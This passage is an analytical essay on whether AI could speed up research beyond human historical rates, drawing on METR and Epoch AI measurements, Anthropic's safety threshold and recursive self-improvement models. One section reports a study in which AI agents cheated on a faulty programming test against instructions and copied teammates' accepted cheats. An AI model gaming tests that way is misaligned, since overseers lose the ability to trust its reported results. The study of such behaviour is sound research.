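The conclusion therefore holds even if 25-fold is a large overestimate. It depends much more on whether AI systems can take over all of research, including the experiments, and on whether a formula fitted to slow growth still applies when research effort is hundreds of times greater than today's.

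### Is that 600 times faster?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also puts the growth of AI's contribution at 600 times or more the growth of human research effort. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, and 2,400 divided by 4 is 600. But a ratio of percentages changes with the period one chooses:

| Period | AI research effort | Human research effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 31% | 0.33% | 94 |
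| One year | 2,400% | 4% | 600 |
| Ten years | 9.5 quadrillion % | 48% | 200 trillion |

Continuous growth rates avoid this problem. They are 322% a year (ln 25) for AI research effort and 3.9% a year (ln 1.04) for human research effort, so AI research effort grows about 82 times as fast over any period. It doubles every 2.6 months, while human research effort doubles every 18 years.

A ratio of 82 is still enormous. The bigger uncertainty is whether the 25-fold figure measures research at all.

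### Copies and research

The estimate assumes that research effort rises in line with the number of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this reasonable but accept that others might disagree. Even if each copy works as well as a human researcher, having 25 times as many researchers initially speeds up progress only 11-fold with a λ of 0.75, and fivefold with a λ of 0.5. Copies of one model might also duplicate more work than people do, because they share the same training and are likely to try similar ideas.

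MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold an underestimate, because developers can use extra computing to run smarter models instead of more copies, and a smarter researcher may be worth more than any number of ordinary ones. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Developers do mostly run models close to the best available, so the number of copies is not actually growing 25-fold a year, and nobody has measured how much research the smarter models do in place of the extra copies.

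### Updating the inputs

The tenfold efficiency gain is probably too high. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, by about 1.35-fold a year according to the paper's notes. Cheaper chips also help companies buy more computing, so the calculation counts them twice. The data on training also give weaker support than they seem to. According to another note, halving the cost of running a language model by making it smaller takes about four times as much effective training computing, so a tenfold gain in training makes models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run.

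Tadepalli's highest estimate of efficiency, which leaves out cheaper hardware, is also 3.2-fold a year. Computing, on the other hand, has grown faster than 2.5-fold by some of Epoch AI's more recent estimates. Combining these newer figures gives:

| Efficiency gain a year | Growth in computing a year | Growth in possible copies | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (original estimate) | 2.5-fold | 25-fold | 2.6 months |
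| 3.2-fold (Tadepalli's highest) | 4.6-fold (capacity to run agents) | 15-fold | 3.1 months |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's pooled rate) | 3.3-fold (all AI computing) | 8-fold | 3.9 months |
| 1.1-fold (Tadepalli's lowest) | 3.3-fold (all AI computing) | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months |

The continuous growth rates in the new rows are 33 to 69 times the human rate. Growth of about 8 to 15-fold a year seems a better estimate than 25-fold, though it still describes how many copies companies could run rather than how much research those copies would do.

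### Time horizons

Other measures track what the best models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about a revised version of the test, estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year by early 2026, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or again about tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about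 an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

The horizon grows at a continuous rate of 231% a year, or about tenfold, but this doesn't mean that models become ten times as capable every year. Suppose that a model has the same chance in every hour of work of making a mistake that makes it fail the task. With a one-hour horizon, it gets through each hour 50% of the time. A ten-hour horizon requires a success rate of 93% an hour, and a 27-hour horizon requires 97.5%. The same improvement looks explosive when measured by the horizon, which grows 27-fold, and modest when measured by the hourly success rate, which less than doubles, as with the medical scan that halves its misses every decade.

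Nobody knows how the length of the longest project that a team of people had a 50% chance of finishing changed between 1900 and 2000, so dividing 231% by the baseline of 1 to 5% would compare two different things. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and they have answers that METR can check.

### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so the record can continue after models master a test and it is dropped. In a mathematics index that Epoch AI built with a similar method, the chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, multiplied by a number for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

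The method determines differences between models but not a zero point. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the mathematics index to match its main index. Like IQ, the mathematics index therefore has an arbitrary zero, so its rise of 14 points a year can't be converted into a percentage and compared with economic growth.

The index can still show whether progress has sped up, because changes in the number of points gained each year don't depend on where its zero is set. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the main index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The best fit for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which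 work through a problem in writing before answering. Progress was two to three times as fast for the reasoning models.

Several curves that bend upwards fit the data nearly as well, including some that reach infinity on a definite date, so we can't tell from the data which shape is right. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI points out that the other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

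### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether AI was already speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

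The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

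METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The assessors also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

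A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company counts AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress if overall capabilities improve, or seem about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of this assessment was worded with less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

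### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and computers for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for other values and gets a range of four to nine times. Faster progress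 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

Cotra means by this that researchers do everything ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because teams have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others.

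The calculation magnifies any error in the figure it starts from. Applying the same simple assumptions to METR's other results, before any allowance for used-up ideas, gives:

| Analysis | Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Main result | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

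The staff's own figure is consistent with the main result, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. A labour speed-up of several times seems likely, and a tenfold one is possible. Whether such gains would build on one another depends on how quickly further improvements get harder.

### A different baseline

METR's factor of two is relative to Anthropic's own recent past, not to the long-run growth of human problem-solving. That past was already unusual, because leading AI companies were more than doubling both their staff and their training compute every year. If all of civilisation had sped up by a factor of two, output per person in the leading economies would be growing by 4% a year instead of 2%, but METR did not measure a speed-up of that kind.

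A forecaster also cannot multiply the two baselines together, for example by doubling the ratio of 82 because the pace at Anthropic has doubled. The ratio compares growth in the number of possible copies with growth in human research, while the doubling compares two slopes on a scale of test scores.

### A problem with a dated human record

Comparing people and AI directly requires a problem on which both have made progress, measured in the same unit. The exponent of matrix multiplication is a rare example. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications of individual numbers. The exponent, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

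| Date | Best proved exponent | Work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 8 times |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 7 times |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 times |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 5.17 times |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

People proved every result on the matrix multiplication exponent from Volker Strassen's in 1969 up to 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable for complex numbers. On 24 November it released a second proof, that no lower exponent is possible, and formalised the exact value in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Earlier lower bounds had improved only the constant in front of n², so they did not rule out an exponent of 2.

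Mathematicians had been stuck for decades, but they re-proved the first result within weeks of seeing it. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result before the end of October, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. This speed suggests that mathematicians had lacked an idea rather than the skill to carry it out.

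Human progress on this problem came in bursts, so there is no meaningful ratio between the AI's speed and people's. Between 1990 and 2024, people lowered the exponent by an average of 0.00012 a year, and at that pace the remaining drop of 0.121 would have taken about a thousand years. At the 1969 to 1990 pace of 0.021 a year, it would have taken six. Comparing dates also ignores how many people worked on the problem and how much computing OpenAI used.

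The result has no immediate practical use, since the savings appear only for extremely large matrices. It is strong evidence that AI can solve a famous problem on which experts had almost stopped making progress, but it doesn't measure how fast AI does mathematics.

### Why such successes can't stand for science

People hear about the matrix exponent because the AI succeeded. If AI systems attempt 1,000 old problems and solve ten, each of the ten may look like decades of human work done in a week, while the other 990 attract no attention. A fair comparison would fix the list of problems in advance and count the failures.

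METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery and found large differences between fields. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed six security flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to a public archive in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, though the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. METR saw no clear acceleration on seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish.

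One of those seven was the matrix exponent. In August, all the proofs in its record were by humans, and less than two months later OpenAI's model had surpassed them all. A flat trend is therefore poor evidence that AI will not soon change a field. METR also points out that companies may keep some of their discoveries secret.

Security flaws, proofs and running times are also easy to check. Most scientific results are harder to check. A new theory of how cells age may take years of experiments to test, and scientists judge its importance by argument rather than by a score. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked at a broad collection of papers and found the fastest growth in AI research itself. Since 2022, the numbers of figures, tables and theorems per paper had not risen, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become less common. Output per author had risen, but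 mostly because more authors shared each paper.

Brand's data end in June 2026, before the largest mathematical results, and counting figures and theorems doesn't measure whether ideas improved. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted an uneven pattern, with the greatest acceleration in subjects that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and much less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

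## Which features of AI could outpace human history

A measured growth rate is a good guide to the future only while its causes stay the same. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. American data from a time when the Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate had shown that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, a trade-off called the Phillips curve. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it and planned around it, so the trade-off no longer held. Lucas advised modeling the causes of a trend and working out how a change would affect them.

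Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied this critique to human history. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further progress, but nobody could use them to get a larger brain, faster neurons or a better basic design for thinking. An AI could make all three improvements, so he expected it to grow far faster than the human curve.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law. Suppose that engineers who think at a constant speed make computers twice as fast every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe the numbers, but he did expect progress to accelerate, because minds running a million times faster than ours would hardly need another 18 months to design the next chip.

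His premise is slightly too strong, because better food and schooling probably improved how well people's brains work. But the size, speed and basic structure of the brain barely changed during the growth that the baseline measures, so the record can't show what happens when they do change. The Lucas critique therefore implies that AI progress could be either faster or slower than the baseline suggests. The case for faster growth has to come from specific advantages of AI.

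### Hanson's warning about exceptions

Hanson had already answered this kind of argument in 2008, in blog posts that Yudkowsky quotes. He wrote that new theories are easy to invent and hard to test when they concern something far from experience. He wanted people to show that an abstraction was useful for familiar things before they applied it to the distant future. He also predicted that insiders would find reasons why the next great change was an exception to past patterns, as they had with internet companies in the dotcom boom. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*, he says Yudkowsky's claim is about a sudden, large and lasting jump in the world economy's growth rate, and argues for comparing it with earlier jumps.

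Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works well for this year's Christmas shopping, which is much like last year's. He expected it to do worse when a new case differs more from the old cases than the old cases differ from each other. He also thought Hanson's forecasts of the next doubling time were more precise than anyone's knowledge allowed. But he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own model predicted only a direction.

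Hanson's demand for evidence was reasonable in 2008, and it is easier to meet now that researchers can observe some of these advantages in working systems. Yudkowsky also credits him with a useful test, which is to ask why people lack each supposed advantage of AI and why AI wouldn't face each human obstacle.

### Copying a trained mind

It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a researcher, and the next one has to start from the beginning. The number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year. But once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. A commenter on the forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* points out that it is hard to train a student to the level of an unusually accomplished person, and that a direct copy would lose much less knowledge.

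The best demonstrations come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and in 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a multi-year community project to write a computer-checked proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents running a Claude model completed such a proof in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

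The company Axiom Math then worked on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced a computer-checked version in 24 days.

The AI agents could start from published arguments that mathematicians had to discover, so their few weeks of work do not amount to decades of mathematics. A fairer comparison for the Fermat proof is Buzzard's project, which was still under way after two years. The Axiom project also involved more than translation, since the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record and proved a new result in group theory. People did part of this work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized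 in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) lists 31 human contributors and includes the initial blueprint that the team gave the agents.

A second attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem gives some idea of what extra copies add. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing it, about nine times as fast as the first project. The team wrote only a third as many tokens in total, so it produced text about three times as fast. If the "dozens" of agents in the first project were 50, the second project used 20 times as many agents to write three times as much per hour.

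Even the threefold increase may not come entirely from the extra agents, because the second team used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas, or intermediate results, from the first project. Both probably helped it finish with less text.

Coordination problems limit the value of running more copies of an AI. In early attempts at the first proof, agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic solved this with a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs. Mathematical proofs are also easier to divide than most other research, because agents can work on separate statements and a computer can check each one.

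### Running it faster

Human neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and nothing in recorded history has made them faster. Calculators and search engines speed up particular tasks, but the person using them still thinks at the same speed.

Making researchers faster can help more than adding researchers when each step depends on the one before. No number of inventors could have produced the transistor before someone discovered electricity. Yudkowsky notes that Intel could afford many more researchers but hadn't hired twice as many to produce new chips twice as fast. He takes this as a sign that the most valuable discoveries could only be made after earlier ones.

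Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode, already available to customers, that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, so a fixed budget buys half as much text. The new models are also up to 30% faster than the previous versions. These gains are useful but far smaller than the million-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky considered physically possible.

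Laboratory equipment sets another limit. Physicists share particle accelerators and astronomers share telescopes, so thinking twice as fast would mostly leave them waiting longer for their turn. Yudkowsky argued that such fields are unusual, because most laboratories shut down at night. If a laboratory is open for eight hours a day, researchers who never slept could triple its working hours without buying any equipment. After that, they would need more or faster instruments.

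Yudkowsky did not expect faster chips to drive an intelligence explosion. Processors had hardly become faster at carrying out sequential steps since 2004, and he thought better methods would matter more.

### Giving it more computation

Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, a difference that took millions of years to evolve. Average brain size has hardly changed over the baseline period. Civilisation has gained computing power by adding people, recently at about 1% a year, and by building machines.

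AI developers can give a single model more computing power, both during training and when it works on a problem. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the models' test scores have risen steadily. Developers also improved their methods and data over those years. The rising scores are strong evidence that these changes together improve models, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from computing power alone.

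The human evidence doesn't help much, because although brain size correlates at about 0.3 with mental test scores, childhood nutrition could influence both. Yudkowsky thought better "algorithms" explained most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. Sceptics argue that many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, in which case even fivefold annual growth in computing would produce only steady improvement.

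The amount of computing needed to match human research may be smaller than it looks. Yudkowsky multiplied the world's population by a rough estimate of the brain's activity and got about 10²⁶ operations a second. He then listed reasons why only a tiny part of this goes into science:

- Most people are not researchers, and some researchers contribute little.
- Researchers sleep, take time off and spend part of their working day on other tasks.
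- Each of them spends years learning what others already know.
- They communicate slowly, in words, so they repeat much of one another's thinking.
- Institutions reject some good ideas and direct talented people to unimportant problems.

The first two items alone make a large difference. The world's 12 million full-time-equivalent researchers are about 0.15% of its 8.1 billion people. If each works 45 of the 168 hours in a week, research takes up roughly one in every 2,500 hours of human brain time.

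Hanson's test applies here too. People spend most of their time on things other than research because someone has to grow food, raise children and run the economy. AI companies also have to serve paying customers, so they can't devote all their computing to research.

### Redesigning its methods

People can't rewrite the basic processes by which their neurons learn, but they have developed better methods of thinking, such as notation, statistics and controlled experiments, and taught them to others. There is no good record of how fast these methods improved, though the technology that came out of them has grown by 1 to 2% a year.

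AI systems are already good at improving software. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude optimised more than 30 programs that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules, making them about four times as fast on average in just under four weeks. Claude made existing models run more efficiently but did not invent a new way to predict molecules.

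Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days to answer each, with $3,000 for running the model plus additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. In both runs, the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. It spent less than half its model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research, it added caveats instead of finding a better design. Repeating one test with another developer's model produced nearly all the same failures.

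Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written text. Developers have since released stronger models. AI's later proof about matrix multiplication shows that a model can find an important idea that experts missed. But a proof is either correct or not, whereas nobody can automatically check whether a research question is worth pursuing or whether it is time to start again.

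The room for improvement also depends on how good the first methods are. *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that a system with fixed computing resources can't improve itself enormously if its methods are already close to the best possible. Some limits hold even for a superintelligent AI. For example, OpenAI's second proof about matrix multiplication rules out any method with an exponent below 9/4.

A reply to the post argues that AI research is still far from such limits, because researchers overlook good ideas for years. In 2000, a paper in Nature described a benefit of ReLU, a simple rule for how strongly an artificial neuron responds. The field largely ignored it until others rediscovered it around 2010, and it became standard by 2015. If old papers contain many more such ideas, an AI that could read and test them all might improve quickly. But these gains would run out, and nobody knows how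 many of the neglected ideas work.

### Sharing information more fully

Writing, print and the internet let ideas reach far more people than speech could, but a reader still has to reconstruct the writer's thinking from words. In principle, one AI could send another a complete copy of its internal state, including half-finished ideas that it couldn't easily put into words.

Yudkowsky used Kasparov's 1999 chess win over the World team to illustrate what people lose by communicating in words. The game lasted four months and 62 moves, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move, and the team played far better than its strongest individual members. Yudkowsky estimated that Kasparov, with 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), had beaten thousands of people with about 10¹⁸ synapses between them. If the players had been AIs, they could have copied the best player's skill, or copied one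 player's understanding of a position to a hundred others so they could explore it further.

He later conceded in a note that Kasparov had been reading the World team's online discussions during the game, while the team couldn't see Kasparov's thinking. Kasparov could use their analysis as well as his own, so the game wasn't a clean test of one mind against thousands. Counting synapses is also misleading, since many voters were too weak at chess to add much. The game is better evidence that a coordinated group can outplay its members than that groups waste nearly all their brainpower.

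Today's agents mostly share text, as people do. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used an ordinary database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Such projects show that AI teams can use human methods of communication on a large scale, but they don't test the direct exchange of internal states that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Better communication also helps bad habits spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Agents could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest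 work.

Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, cheating spread from one planted cheater. Three rounds after the first agents could have copied it, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

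The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit was also less persistent than the main figures suggest, because every agent in the networks followed the rules on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and studied only programming, so we don't know how often such copying happens in ordinary work.

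AI agents copy rule-breaking, as people do, which helps explain why mathematics suits large teams of agents so well. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof however many agents accept it, but a bad experiment or misleading result can spread through a team that has no equally reliable check.

### When one step can't speed up

All five advantages help less if some part of the work stays slow. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including a 20-day experiment that nobody can shorten. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the other 80 days become eight and the whole project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so AI could make it at most five times as fast.

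In general, if a share f of the work can't speed up and the rest goes s times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

which can never exceed 1/f. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

Charles Jones, the economist behind the idea production function, describes the tasks that machines can't do as "weak links", because they limit an economy's output even when machines do many other tasks almost for free. Growth can continue as machines take over more of these tasks, but the benefits arrive more slowly than the machines' best abilities would suggest.

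The limit is looser if researchers can partly replace the slow step, for instance by using better analysis to get more from each experiment. Growiec and colleagues' estimates for American research put the elasticity of substitution between people and equipment at about 0.75. If equipment makes up 20% of research costs, multiplying the other input by s then raises output by a factor of

(0.8 × s^(−1/3) + 0.2)^(−3).

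The result is very different from the fixed experiment:

| Increase in the other 80% | Gain with a fixed 20% step | Gain with an elasticity of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 5.4 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 times | 46 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 125 times |

The last rows extrapolate far beyond the data, which come from five decades of moderate change. But they show that a bottleneck's effect depends both on its size and on how easily people or AIs can work around it.

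A slow step also limits how quickly a laboratory can finish one project more than it limits how many projects the laboratory can run at once. A laboratory that can afford ten sets of equipment can run ten 20-day experiments at the same time. Running experiments in parallel helps most when the projects don't depend on one another's results.

Yudkowsky answered the bottleneck argument by saying that the slow step would get faster. Laboratories have had little reason to buy much faster instruments while slow human thinking limited their progress. Once instruments became the main obstacle, investment would move to them. In the example, cutting the experiment to ten days would raise the maximum speed-up from fivefold to tenfold. He accepted, though, that building equipment takes much longer than rewriting a program, so physical work could still delay an AI that had run out of quick improvements.

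In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to continue improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

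They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and would next ask whether simulated tests or different regulations could make trials faster. They partly agree with Yudkowsky's reply, but they expect institutions to change much more slowly than he expects an AI to find a way round them. Past experience supports their view for medicines and other products that need public approval. It is less informative about AI research, because a company can test a new training method on its own computers without waiting for a regulator. Computing power for experiments is a more likely bottleneck there.

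Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, judging what to study could become the slowest step in AI research. Their main evidence is the experiment with the two rejected papers, but all three helped run that experiment, so it isn't independent support for their view.

### Which advantages have the best evidence

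The evidence is strongest for copying. Developers routinely copy AI systems, and teams of agents have finished large projects in days, although the gain from each additional copy is uncertain. More computation comes second, because test scores have risen for years as training runs have grown. Running the systems faster comes third. It certainly works, but the measured gains are small.

Redesigning methods ranks fourth. It has worked well in software engineering but poorly so far in open-ended research. Fuller sharing ranks last because large teams still communicate in text and can spread mistakes as well as discoveries.

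Yudkowsky ranked the likely effects in almost the opposite order, with more minds mattering least, larger or faster minds more, and better-designed minds most. The two rankings are compatible, because an advantage can be powerful even if nobody has tested it properly. More copies add research effort, so forecasters can adjust the baseline by substituting that effort for the 4% growth in human researchers in the idea production function. A better-designed mind might change how much progress each unit of effort produces, and there is very little evidence about that in human history.

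## Whether AI improvement feeds on itself

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Moore's law, researchers run on the chips they design, so successive doublings of speed take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the total time converges on 36 months. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same process in 1985, with a first doubling of two years and infinite speed after four. Both versions assume that every doubling takes as much thinking as the one before.

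Robin Hanson challenged that assumption in September 1998, when Yudkowsky had an early version online. He asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace of progress. It could hardly be all of humanity's, because the world's population had tripled since 1930 and computers were not improving three times as fast. The number of chip researchers didn't seem to set it either, since the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion as more people joined the field. Hanson had no figures for this and asked the mailing list for some. Bloom and colleagues later found that the same pace of progress took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Yudkowsky replied at the time that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider the scenario plausible as it stood.

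Hanson was right that chips get harder to improve, but the difficulty has risen too slowly to stop this loop. An 18-fold fall in research productivity over about 21 doublings is a loss of roughly 13% per doubling. After each doubling, researchers who ran on the chips would think twice as fast but lose 13% of their productivity, so they would finish the next doubling 1.74 times as quickly. The first three doublings would take 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months, and speed would reach infinity after 42 months instead of 36.

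A weaker part of the thought experiment is its assumption that thinking alone is enough. Chip makers also have to build factories and install equipment, and faster engineers wouldn't shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

### Feedback that fades

Many tools speed up their own development without taking off. Engineers at a photocopier company, for example, can copy drawings and reports instead of redoing them by hand, so they finish the next photocopier a little sooner. But if they used to spend 5% of their time copying by hand, even a perfect photocopier would make them only about 5% faster, so better photocopiers can't keep speeding up their work.

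Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that almost every technology in history has contributed to its own improvement in this loose sense. They ask the narrower question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. The photocopier could not sustain this kind of acceleration because copying is only a small part of engineering. An AI that could do all of AI research would not have that limit, but it would still face problems that get harder.

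### The threshold at r = 1

The idea production function can describe this case. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If AI systems do all the research, effort L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L in the formula gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, or λ/β, is above 1. It slows down if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which has its threshold at 1 too.)

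The table follows four doublings, a 16-fold improvement in all. It sets λ at 0.75 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 12 months | 7.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 29 months |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 38 months |
| 1 | 0.75 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 63 months |
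| 0.31 | 2.4 | 12 months | 38 | 118 | 371 | 45 years |

With an r of 1.5, the remaining doublings get short enough for A to reach infinity after about 75 months. With an r of 0.75, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The last row uses the whole-economy values from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where the loop hardly matters after the second doubling.

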